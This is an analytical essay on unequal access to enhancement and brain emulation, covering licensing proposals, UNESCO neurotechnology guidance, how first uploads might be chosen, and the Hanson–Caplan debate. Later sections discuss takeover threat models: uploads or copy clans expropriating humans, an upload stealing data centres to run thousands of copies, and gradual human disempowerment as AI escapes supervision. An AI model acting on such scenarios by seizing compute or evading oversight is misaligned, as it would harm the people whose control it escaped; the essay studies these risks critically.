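Buchanan, Cole and Keohane want an international body to make licensing fairer and harder to resist. Their Global Institute for Justice in Innovation would cover medicines for poor countries, and they also mention drugs that improve thinking and technologies that extend years of vigorous life. The institute would keep a watchlist of products that were spreading too slowly. It would first warn the producer in private, then make the warning public if nothing changed. As a last resort, it would authorise particular countries to license the product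 for perhaps one to ten years. The institute would pay the patent owner itself, so that royalties didn't push the price back up. It would pay more than the conventional royalty but less than the owner could earn from a monopoly.

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane suggest an assembly of 32 members, with eight each from rich countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and patent-holding firms. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. Developing countries and NGOs would therefore have to win over most of the rich countries or most of the firms. Buchanan and his colleagues expect that the threat of licensing would usually be enough to bring prices down.

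Nobody has set up the institute, perhaps because of obstacles described in the proposal. The institute would need support from the United States, Japan and the European Union, which are home to many of the firms that would lose money. Members could ignore an authorisation or leave after giving notice. Patent owners might still sue governments under investment treaties for indirect expropriation.

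Funding is another weak point. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a public fund that would reward drug companies according to how much disease their products prevented. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane doubt that companies would trust governments to keep paying into it. A 1970 United Nations resolution committed rich countries to aim to give 0.7 percent of national product in aid, but by 2007 only five small European countries were exceeding that target. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane's own institute would mostly need money in reserve, and they point out that governments already make such commitments to the International Monetary Fund. This is a reasonable answer for a few medicines, but an enhancement that people everywhere needed to keep their jobs could cost far more.

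The international instrument governments have adopted is much weaker. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on. It covers brain implants, headbands and other devices that interact with the nervous system. Smedley (2025) reports that investment in neurotechnology rose by 700 percent between 2014 and 2021.

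A UNESCO brochure from January 2026 summarises the main provisions. Governments should prioritise fair access to reliable neurotechnology, especially for health, regardless of income or location. The provisions on enhancement are more cautious. Laws on enhancement should not worsen social inequality, and nobody should use neurotechnology to boost the performance of healthy children. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that governments should prohibit uses of enhancement that undermine equal opportunity. On a strict reading, governments might have to ban a device that Buchanan would subsidise, because any device that only some people can afford undermines equal opportunity until subsidies make it widely available. UNESCO offers assessment tools and training, but governments would have to pay for wide access themselves.

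### People who refuse

Free access doesn't protect people who don't want the treatment. Suppose Anna refuses the better treatment and Ben accepts it. She ends at −15, the same as if she couldn't afford it. Making the treatment free would make this result more likely, because more of her rivals would accept. Some people would refuse for religious reasons, and others because they feared the side effects or had a medical condition that made the treatment dangerous. If people lose their careers by refusing, many will accept a treatment they would otherwise have turned down.

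People who accept enhancement may also fall behind. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which technology keeps improving and each enhanced generation risks losing out to the next. Someone who got an implant at 20 might need a better one at 30, while someone whose parents chose genetic edits before birth might be unable to upgrade.

Defenders can reply that societies already put this sort of pressure on people. An adult who can't read has few good jobs to choose from, and most countries make schooling compulsory, yet hardly anyone thinks literacy should have spread more slowly. This reply is good for safe, reversible enhancements but much weaker for brain surgery or genetic changes that pass to descendants, because learning to read carries no comparable risk.

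People who think justice is about opportunity might also say that society owes people who refuse enhancement nothing beyond the offer of it. Arneson favours theories that take account of personal responsibility, though he does not apply them to this case. The problem with this answer is that refusers choose only to go without the treatment. How much that disadvantages them is determined by other people's choices, when employers redesign jobs and rivals accept enhancement.

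The UNESCO Recommendation would give some direct protection to people who refuse enhancement. Under it, neurotechnology at work should be strictly voluntary, and workers should be free to withdraw at any time and be involved in decisions about its use. Governments should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's report on the Recommendation. A law can stop an employer from demanding an implant, but most of the indirect pressure would come from employers promoting whoever does the best work, which would be much harder to stop.

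Stronger protection would make people's livelihoods depend less on outcompeting others. Governments could guarantee an income, pay firms to keep jobs that unenhanced people can do, and protect every citizen's vote regardless of ability. The earlier example suggests when this would be affordable. With the better treatment, Ben gains 17 units if Anna refuses, so he could pay her the 15 she loses and still be 2 ahead. With the weaker one, he gains only 10, and no payment could make both of them better off than before. So if an enhancement is worth its real cost, the people who take it can compensate those who refuse, at least in money. But Ben would have to keep paying Anna for as long as the gap lasted, even though he no longer needed her work and his side could probably outvote hers.

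## Who would be uploaded first, and the case for starting early

People who get ahead could more credibly promise to keep paying those left behind if both groups had already set up the courts and taxes to enforce that promise. Some writers therefore want to start using powerful technologies early, while they are still weak and expensive, so that the people who go first depend on the same institutions as everyone else. They have developed this argument most fully for whole brain emulation. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an upload, so the choice of whom to upload first might shape a large part of the later population.

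Different ways of choosing who is uploaded first would pick very different people. A committee could look for the most suitable volunteer, a company could upload whoever paid, or investors could fund the people they expected to earn the most.

### Choosing by committee

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) treats the choice of whom to upload first as a safety problem. It likens the choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have", because it assumes that an upload would inherit the scanned person's memories, personality and values and would inevitably become superintelligent.

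Feygin and colleagues look at how NASA chose the first astronauts and how the Human Genome Project chose its DNA donors to decide who should be uploaded first, and would not leave the choice to a popular vote. NASA took volunteers and trained them for a year, and a similar period would give upload candidates time to change their minds. The genome project barred its own laboratory staff from donating, partly because they might have felt pressure to agree. Feygin and colleagues would bar the research team and their relatives for the same reason.

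The selection has three stages. The team first advertises as widely as it can afford and collects basic facts and a short essay from each applicant. Applicants must be between 21 and 65, with the upper limit borrowed from a law on airline pilots. The team rejects anyone with a significant brain injury, dementia, a conviction for violent crime, or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The remaining applicants then take tests of personality, values and intelligence, which are deliberately tedious so that only committed applicants finish. Finally, a small group lives with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, because it is harder to put on an act for months than on a form.

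For Feygin and colleagues, the ideal candidate is compassionate, dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time, cares little about power and has experience in AI research. If possible, they would upload a team of AI safety researchers at once, to reduce the danger from any one upload that behaved badly.

Some of these wishes conflict. The paper asks for candidates from many cultures, but a preference for AI safety researchers would shrink the pool to a small profession. It also proposes lifelong support for donors, because the upload and the staff would know all their secrets, and suggests asking their families for consent too. Much of this makes sense only if the donor survives the scan, but with present methods a healthy 30-year-old volunteer would have to die first. The people most willing to take part might already be dying, and the rules on age and brain disease would exclude many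 of them. Robin Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if it were easier to get permission to experiment on their brains.

A committee could probably avoid uploading somebody cruel. It would have much more trouble predicting how a kind person would behave after centuries of experience and being copied a million times, because psychologists have tested their questionnaires only on people living ordinary human lives. The committee's choice would also stop mattering once a rival laboratory could upload people, since the rival could scan anyone it liked.

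### Choosing by ability to pay

Without an effective committee, the first people uploaded might be those who could afford it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much that would cost. Many of its calculations were done with the help of an AI model, and it presents them as rough.

Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years of microscope time and cost around $100 billion. A cheaper method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue 16 to 24 times in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections between neurons. With faster optics than the most advanced version now uses, about 16,000 microscopes, costing roughly $4 billion at today's prices, could scan a brain in a year. Nobody has yet combined those optics with the necessary tissue preparation, and the price would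 rise if each sample needed several rounds of staining.

The upload then needs a computer that can keep in memory the state of each of the human brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor. At $2 per chip per hour, running the upload would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million a year. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads, even if they did nothing else.

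Suppose, for illustration, that running costs halved every two years, though nobody knows whether they would. Falling from $175 million to $20,000 a year would take about 13 halvings, or about 26 years. Starting from $700 million would add only four years. A slower rate would matter more. If costs halved every three years, the wait from $175 million would be about 39 years.

The same arithmetic gives the access lag between richer and poorer buyers. Somebody who could spend $1 million a year would wait about 15 years, 11 years less than somebody who could spend $20,000 a year. Each tenfold difference in budget adds six to seven years to the lag. The LessWrong analysis estimates that an upload could run at up to about five times human speed, so an 11-year head start could give it more than 50 years of experience.

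Scanning a brain may get cheaper more slowly than running the upload, because a scan needs microscopes, chemicals and thousands of people to make the equipment and process the tissue. If so, the scan would become the main barrier for people who are comfortable but not rich.

All these figures depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and point out that a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. With a two-year halving time, every thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 20 years, so the full range covers about a century.

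Early uploads might not gain much power. According to the LessWrong analysis, artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will probably arrive before human emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, also concludes that emulations will not come soon and, if they ever come, will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. If running an upload costs $40,000 an hour, the middle LessWrong estimate, an hour's worth of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed. A senior professional charges about $200 an hour, and a leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents.

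A billionaire who bought an upload at these prices would be buying a longer life. This would widen the welfare gap between rich and poor and could let one person hold a fortune for centuries. But the upload itself would give the billionaire hardly any advantage in work or war.

### Choosing by expected earnings

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that computers become powerful enough to run a brain before anyone learns to program human-level AI. Human work then stays valuable, and uploads can do it. Investors don't need candidates to be rich or kind, because they can lend candidates the cost of uploading and collect repayment from the uploads' wages.

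The investment is so profitable because uploads can be copied. A child takes about twenty years to become a lawyer, but a copy of a lawyer can start work as soon as it has hardware to run on. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to make a copy if the copy's life would be worth living.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, and the uploaded lawyer thinks a copy could live well enough on $40,000, including its hardware. She borrows money to make a copy, the copy repays the loan from its earnings, and she makes another. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers fees, but she has a reason to keep making copies until a lawyer earns only about $40,000. Other uploads may refuse to copy themselves for such low pay, but one willing lawyer is enough to bring wages down. Most contract lawyers could end up as copies of her, while human lawyers and less willing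 uploads lose their jobs.

The same thing can happen in other professions. If a job pays well enough to cover the cost of training, somebody will lend an upload the money to learn it. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. But wages would fall for both humans and uploads, even as the economy's total wealth grew.

Investors would therefore look for capable people who would accept low wages and still value a hard life. Hanson expects them to favour candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". He developed the scenario in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarises the book's prediction that about a thousand "copy clans", each descended from one elite human, would dominate the population. Uploads unwilling to make short-lived copies of themselves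 would lose out.

Feygin and colleagues' committee might well reject these people, because it wants somebody who has been content for years, while the market would reward somebody who could tolerate almost anything. The market would also keep selecting after the first upload, since the copies that accepted the worst terms would multiply fastest. Even a committee that chose well at first would have to control later copying, or investors could undo its work within a few rounds of copying.

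The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, is more pessimistic and expects the people who control the scans to copy docile workers and treat them as slaves. Hanson replies in a blog post, *Caplan Debate Status*, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will. This is a good reply about the first scan, but it applies much less to later copies, because whoever held the file could run it on terms the original person never accepted.

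At the prices in the LessWrong analysis, no investor would lend money to an upload. Its work would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper to compete with the $200-an-hour professional. That would take about 11 to 15 years if costs halved every two years, and by then the upload would probably have to compete with AI too. Choosing whom to upload first by earnings therefore depends on Hanson's premise that AI is hard, which looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 1994.

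### Why delay could make the lead larger

If Hanson is right about copying, a handful of people could gain an enormous lead. The first uploads would have more experience than later ones, lower costs and a proven record with employers. If making a new upload is expensive and copying an existing one is cheap, employers would have little reason to try anyone new. Hanson writes that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job.

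A government might respond by delaying the technology. Hanson thinks this would make the inequality worse, because computers would keep improving while brain research made no progress. For example, if hardware costs halved every two years, a ten-year delay would let the first upload's backers run 32 times as many copies for the same money. They could also run the copies faster. He concludes that anyone who wants a fair transition should speed up the research.

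*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates 100,000 possible futures. Emulation arrives once the hardware, the scanning technology and the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model are all ready. Hardware came last in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064.

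Sandberg then asked how many uploads a million dollars could run on the day the technology arrived. If hardware was the last requirement to be met, the answer was one at most. The first uploads would be expensive and multiply slowly, and successful animal emulations would give years of warning. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the computers would already be available. The results were still concentrated below 1,000 uploads, but some ran into the billions, and Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those.

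So a delay in brain research enlarges the lead only if it lasts until after affordable hardware exists. A ten-year pause would do no harm of this kind if the necessary computers were 20 years away. It is unclear which situation is more likely. When Sandberg used a different set of data on computing costs, hardware came last in only 32 percent of cases and neuroscience in 51 percent. He says that the model largely combines his own guesses, so it is better for showing how the argument works than for predicting dates.

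Hanson also gives too little attention to the price of scanning. If scans became cheap during the delay, thousands of people could be uploaded first instead of a few dozen. Each would start with faster hardware, but a much larger group would share the lead.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends on the order in which scanning, neuroscience and computing advance. They broadly agree with Hanson that sooner is safer, because slower processors would make the change more gradual. They also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Laboratories could then have many scans stored by the time neuroscientists learned how to run them, and could start emulating many different people at once. If neuroscientists instead learned how to run a brain before they could scan one cheaply, the first person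 scanned would have no competitors. Eckersley and Sandberg consider this second claim weaker than the first and more dependent on the scenario.

A project could scan a few thousand people from many countries and agree not to run any of the uploads until it could run them all. This would combine the early start that Hanson wants with the diverse group that Feygin and colleagues want. But at $4 billion a scan, a thousand scans would cost $4 trillion, so the project would face strong pressure to begin with one person.

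Feygin and colleagues also want to start soon, while limited computing power is still a "natural barrier" to what an upload can do. A weak upload would be easier to correct if the committee had chosen badly. But an early emulation is more likely to be flawed. Hanson expects emulations that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. A rushed programme might put many copies of its volunteers through this before it produced one healthy upload.

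### Hanson's recipe for peace

Even if uploading starts gradually, people who are not uploaded will have little to sell. Hanson argues that they should therefore own part of the new economy. If they hold shares in the firms that lend to uploads, some of the uploads' wages will reach them as profits, and they could stop working and still grow richer.

Whether this works for someone depends on what they own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse has future wages worth $900,000 and $100,000 in shares. If wages fall almost to nothing and shares rise fivefold, she ends up with about $500,000, half of what she had. Her neighbour, who has $500,000 in future wages and $500,000 in shares, ends up with about $2.5 million. Most people who live mainly on wages would be closer to the nurse's position.

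Hanson would let people sell part of their future wages in advance and put the money into a broad investment fund. He admits that people might not do this and might later demand that politicians rescue them. In that case he would rather tax uploads and their copies than ban them, and give the money to the people who had lost out. He notes that, counted per copy, this tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. The taxpayers could soon outnumber the people they supported, so the tax's survival would depend on whether each copy had a vote.

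Besides shared ownership, Hanson wants uploads to live and work among humans, borrow and lend through the same banks, and obey the same laws. He argues that violence is more common between groups who live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners. Short people don't kill all the tall people and take their property, he says, because they have tall friends and know that once this kind of killing starts, blond people might be next. He warns against confining uploads to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property.

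In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares humans in a world of uploads to retirees today. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system workers rely on, and partly because they have close ties to many retirees. The comparison is imperfect because workers also expect to retire one day, while uploads would not expect to become human. Hanson replies that retired uploads would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans, so working uploads would still have a reason to protect property.

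This mechanism is reasonable, though judging how well property has protected weaker groups would take historical evidence. But Hanson's own scenario undermines the part about social ties. In 1994 he described uploads with bodies 7 millimetres tall, living 260 times faster than people do. An hour's conversation with a human would feel like almost 11 days to one of them. He expected fast uploads to form communities at their own speed, which is close to the segregation he warns against. Friendships between humans and fast uploads would be very hard to maintain, and so would juries or parliaments that included both.

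These difficulties would be manageable at five times human speed. A one-hour meeting would feel like five hours to an upload, which could endure the tedium or slow itself down. The best reason for starting early may be that uploads and humans can still take part in the same institutions while hardware is poor.

### A small risk, repeated

Caplan attacked the plan for peace in a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the economics website Econlib. Hanson's uploads live through thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40 percent per human year.

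His figure implies about 100 generations in a year. The chance that all of them leave humans alone is 0.995 to the 100th power, or about 61 percent, so the chance of expropriation is about 39 percent. To keep the yearly risk to 1 percent, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.01 percent.

The result depends heavily on speed. The table applies Caplan's method to three speeds, counting 30 years of an upload's experience as one generation. The first speed is the upper estimate in the LessWrong analysis, the second is Hanson's 1994 example, and the third produces Caplan's figure of 100 generations.

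| Speed compared with humans | Generations per calendar year | Yearly risk if each generation's risk is 0.5% | Yearly risk if each generation's risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.17 | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 260 times | 8.7 | 4.3% | 0.09% |
| 3,000 times | 100 | 39% | 1% |

Nobody has the data to estimate the 0.5 percent. Caplan chose it to show that a risk that sounds small to uploads could be terrible for humans, and the arithmetic supports this. A property system that lasted 2,000 years would be a great success by human standards, but at 3,000 times human speed it would last only eight months.

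Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had meant to offer less reassurance than Caplan thought. He had called a peaceful retirement for humans "a reasonable hope", which is much weaker than a guarantee. He also said that the age of uploads might last only a year or two and that he could say little about what came after. He did not dispute the calculation. Caplan noted this in his rejoinder on Econlib and asked whether Caplan's argument was wrong and, if so, why. A short era doesn't help Hanson much, because at Caplan's rate the risk would reach about 63 percent in two years.

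Caplan doesn't expect the disaster, because he thinks employers would choose uploads so docile that they would never rebel, and humans would stay in charge. His argument is aimed at Hanson's picture, in which uploads are psychologically much like the people around us. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that competition would select the most productive workers, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. If Hanson is right, Caplan's calculation becomes more relevant to Hanson's scenario.

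The calculation's weak point is that it treats each generation's risk as independent, when the risks could have a common cause. Suppose that in one possible future out of 200 the uploads are hostile from the start and take everything in the first generation, while in the other 199 they never do. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but so is the risk for the whole year, because uploads that don't take over in the first generation never will.

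That example is extreme, and less extreme ones help Hanson much less. If half of the possible futures have a risk of 1 percent per generation and the other half have none, the first generation's risk is again 0.5 percent, but the yearly risk is about 32 percent. If a tenth of them have a risk of 5 percent per generation and the rest have none, the yearly risk is about 10 percent. The yearly risk would be small only if most of the danger were concentrated in a few very bad futures.

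There is some reason to expect uploads to share a common cause, because even their hundredth generation, unlike a new generation of humans, might still consist of copies of the same thousand people. If those people respected property, many of their copies might continue to do so. This makes the choice of the first uploads more important and is the best argument for having a careful committee choose them.

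But copies could also make a revolt easier. Hanson's comparison with short people relies on the fact that they can't rise up together, because each doubts that the others would join in. A clan of copies might not have this problem. Oesterheld expects copies to trust each other more than other people do, because they think so similarly, and to coordinate as clans. A clan with a hundred million members might therefore reach the same decision at almost the same time.

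In a later summary on Econlib, Caplan argues that the risk would probably rise over time, because uploads would develop a separate identity and separate social networks within a few generations. By then, humans would contribute nothing to the economy except ownership. Hanson's account of selection supports this, since later copies would have the values that lenders and employers had rewarded, which might differ a lot from those of the first volunteers.

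On the other hand, many possible provocations for a conflict would happen at human speed. Human voters might raise taxes on uploads once a year, for example, however many generations of uploads had passed since the last vote. If uploads would expropriate humans only after a provocation like this, counting upload generations would exaggerate the danger. Caplan's 39 percent is too uncertain to use as an estimate, but Hanson's mechanism would have to be extraordinarily reliable to protect humans from uploads that ran thousands of times faster.

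### When computing power can be stolen

Hanson and Caplan mostly argue about whether uploads would want to take human property. Eckersley and Sandberg look at whether anyone could steal processor time, which uploads need most. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but expect it to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take those computers over.

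Theft would remove the economic limit on copying uploads. In Hanson's scenario, an upload that wants another copy of itself has to persuade a lender that the copy will earn enough to repay the loan. An upload that could break into other people's computers would not need a lender. Within hours, it could run thousands of copies of itself in a stolen data centre, as workers or soldiers, and use them to break into the next one.

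Uploads would also be victims, because anyone who took over an upload's computer could delete, alter or copy it. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and use them as tortured slaves. He expected some uploads to protect themselves by living in physical bodies with skulls that self-destructed if anyone broke in. Fearful uploads might strike first against anyone who seemed able to attack them, which would make peace harder to keep even if most uploads respected property.

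Whether researchers should publish their work also depends on whether computers can be made secure. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if they can. That is plausible, because more groups could then take part and no single one would get far ahead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publishing the software may be more dangerous, because anyone who took over other people's computers could run it on them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because of arguments that security is achievable.

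Hanson is more confident. He thinks well-designed computers can be safe from theft, and he cites operating systems whose core code has a mathematical proof of security and designs that limit what each part of a system can do. Caplan disagreed. Such proofs exist, but they cover only the software they describe. They wouldn't stop a dishonest employee or a government that sent soldiers to the building. Starting early protects less against theft than against fast uploads, because insecure computers would make even slow, expensive uploads worth stealing.

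### If AI comes first

The case for starting early also depends on how much time early work would save. The LessWrong analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring the first human upload forward by only about nine days. Most of this research would save little time because AI could soon do the same work much faster. The slowest step would probably be learning how neurons change with experience over hours and days, and researchers are unlikely to get far on this without near-AGI systems. Even with AGI, the remaining work would take about six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year, because neurons take months to grow in the laboratory and chemical preparation takes weeks.

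Critics add that emulation research could speed up AI itself by showing developers how to imitate parts of the brain. 80,000 Hours notes Bostrom's view that brain-inspired AI is less safe than other kinds. It also warns that if emulation came first, humanity might face two dangerous transitions instead of one, because more capable AI could still follow. The LessWrong analysis estimates that the same $100 million would shift AI's arrival by about a day, so at that scale neither the benefit nor the harm is large. A programme costing tens of billions might shift the arrival of both emulation and AI by more.

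If AGI comes first, Hanson's first few dozen uploads probably won't take over most jobs. Hardware might be plentiful by then, but AI would do the work more cheaply, and copies without wages couldn't repay their loans. An upload, like a human, would have to live on what it already owned and would need others to respect its property. Hanson says in a footnote to his 1994 article that his argument for integration also applies to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt", and in this scenario uploads would be among the people integration was supposed to protect.

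## The argument that unequal power cannot be legislated away

Bans, subsidies and shared institutions all rely on law, which restrains people only while somebody can enforce it. Writers who take the fourth position doubt that anyone could enforce rules on people or machines far more capable than everybody else. They expect the imbalance to survive any legislation and would rather plan for it, an idea much older than the technologies.

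### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that people have rules of justice and property because these rules are useful in the conditions people normally live in. He tests this by imagining other conditions. If nature supplied everything as freely as air, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will keep them alive, whoever owns it.

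Hume then imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humans would have a duty to treat these creatures gently, but no duty of justice towards them. The creatures could keep their possessions only as long as humans let them, and human kindness would be their only protection.

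Hume makes a moral claim and a practical one. The moral claim, that the powerless have no rights, is hard to accept. A baby can't resist anyone, yet stealing a baby's inheritance is unjust as well as unkind. The practical claim is that when the stronger side can break the rules without consequences to itself, only its own kindness restrains it. The argument about enhancement depends only on the practical claim, and babies aren't a counterexample to it because parents, courts and police protect them.

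The creatures would understand their position. *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, points out that they can obey, hand over their possessions and resent their low status, though they have no part in the conventions that create rights. Ordinary people living among far more capable minds could be in the same position.

Animals fit Hume's account well, but his other two examples complicate it. He writes that Europeans were tempted to imagine they stood in the same relation to the "Indians" as to animals, and that they threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. Yet Native Americans fought back. A stronger group may therefore stop respecting a weaker one long before the weaker one is helpless, and may not treat it gently. Hume's last example is women. In many countries, he says, men had reduced women to something like slavery and were strong enough to keep them there,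 but women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of rights. He credits their charm, which is a poor explanation, though a weaker group can gain protection when members of the stronger one take its side. Enhanced people with unenhanced parents, spouses and friends might be divided in this way, but a superintelligence would have no such ties.

### Ethics between near equals

Roger Dearnaley makes a similar argument about uploads in the LessWrong post *3. Uploading*. In his view, human moral instincts keep the peace fairly well among people of roughly equal ability, but work badly when some are far more capable than others. Most people have a conscience, yet societies still need locks and police, and the police can cope because criminals have ordinary human abilities too. An upload would have a human's selfish motives but could run faster, copy itself and perhaps improve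 its own mind.

Dearnaley sees three ways to respond. A society could keep everybody's abilities similar by forbidding uploads from using most of their digital advantages. It could change the ethics of the stronger side, for example by letting people upgrade themselves only if they agreed to become less selfish. Or it could add social controls strong enough to stop the most capable from exploiting the rest. He puts most of his hope in controls and wants a legal system run by a superintelligent AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. He doubts that, without one, people whose IQs differed by more than a factor of two or three could share a society. These ratios are guesses, and IQ scores only rank people against each other, so "twice as smart" has no clear meaning.

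All three responses bring back the problem of enforcement. To keep abilities similar, inspectors would have to catch an upload that secretly upgraded itself. To change people's ethics, a government would need their consent or the means to force them, and Dearnaley expects this to be even harder than building an AI with good values. The AI legal system would be more powerful than anybody it judged, so it would address one imbalance of power by creating a larger one, and people would be treated fairly only if the AI's values led it to do so. Dearnaley accepts this, which is why he thinks safe AI has to come before uploading.

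He also proposes giving each original person one vote, shared among all their copies. That would stop a clan of a million copies from outvoting a city, provided the clan accepted the count.

In the comments below the post, Dearnaley gives a reason for hope that Hume didn't consider. As technology advances, a few angry people with technical skill can do more and more damage, so it becomes too dangerous for an advanced society to have an oppressed class. If he is right, the weak may always be able to make the strong feel their resentment. A commenter replies that this might not protect uploads, because somebody could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. Biological humans can't be switched off, but far more capable minds might be far better at discovering their plots.

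### How law could lose its hold

Enforcement could weaken without any revolt if tax and safety inspectors can no longer understand the accounts and machines they check. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI workers to operate too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to supervise closely. A regulator could hire enhanced inspectors or use AI to keep up, but it would then depend on their loyalty.

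People and companies can also leave. Families have already gone abroad for embryo selection that their own country did not allow, and an upload could in principle cross a border as a file. The country that let it in would gain its work and its taxes, so strict countries would lose power as well as residents. Running an upload in secret would be difficult for now, because each one would need at least 10,000 advanced AI chips and a few governments acting together might be able to control where that many chips went, but it would become easier if hardware got cheaper.

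The third danger is that the people who go first gain a say in who goes next. Tomer Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, describes how this could happen with technology that reshapes brain activity. (Fekete is chief science officer of brain.space, a company that develops ways to measure that activity.) It starts when rich people buy the first treatments and spend their gains on better ones. Education already works a bit like this, but Fekete thinks brain technology could speed up the cycle and extend it to abilities that nobody can train today.

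Enhanced people would also gain influence over the rules of access, and they could misuse it without being greedy. A legislature of enhanced members might sincerely decide that the newest treatment was too dangerous for people who had not yet been enhanced. Fekete does not think any of this is inevitable, since wider access could narrow the gaps instead. His argument is also about technology that doesn't exist yet.

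Fekete's view of regulation would make the cycle harder to stop. He wants the law to judge what people do and not restrict their mental abilities. He argues that exceptional powers of persuasion are no more manipulation than physical strength is assault, and that a state that restricted abilities because somebody might misuse them could restrict almost anything. This rule is sensible for abilities within the human range. But it lets the law act only when somebody threatens, prepares or does harm, and by then a group might already be too powerful to stop. It also doesn't address the harm a gap in power can do when nobody misbehaves, because the stronger side gets better terms in every bargain.

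### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity as a whole could lose power to AI without any AI rebelling. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has seen what happens when institutions don't need people.

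In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers. A company that kept its human staff and careful human oversight would lose business to rivals that didn't. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

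Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might struggle to stop this even while they were still a majority, because the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which weakens the laws that might slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and they think that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

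People could lose power and still live comfortably. In this scenario, called relative disempowerment, they stay rich, or even get richer, through shares and public payments, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Absolute disempowerment is much worse, because AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. These mechanisms are plausible, but there is no data on how strong they would be, because no modern economy has ever managed without human work.

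*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption, because mass unemployment would give people a strong motive to interrupt AI development, and for some years they would still have the votes to do it. Whether they could act in time would depend on how quickly their votes lost influence.

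*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes judging how far the process has gone by whether people still have practical ways to contest or replace the systems they depend on. A town that lets an AI draw up its budget has kept its power if it could go back to human accountants next year. If its last accountant retired ten years ago and nobody can follow the figures, the town has probably lost that power, even if the budget is excellent and the council still votes on it.

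### Why the weaker side might fight first

A group that expects to lose power may fight to prevent it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why this might happen even if both sides are rational and understand each other perfectly. Fighting destroys things, so there is always some division of goods that both sides would prefer to a fight. But they face a commitment problem, because the rising side can't credibly promise not to insist on better terms once it is stronger. Fearon emphasises that the weakening side may fight because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

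*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism can explain coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. It operates wherever nobody can enforce a promise about the future, either because there is no rule of law or because one legislature can't bind the next. A reliable court would solve the problem, so the argument applies to enhanced and unenhanced citizens of one country only if the enhanced might eventually control or defy the courts.

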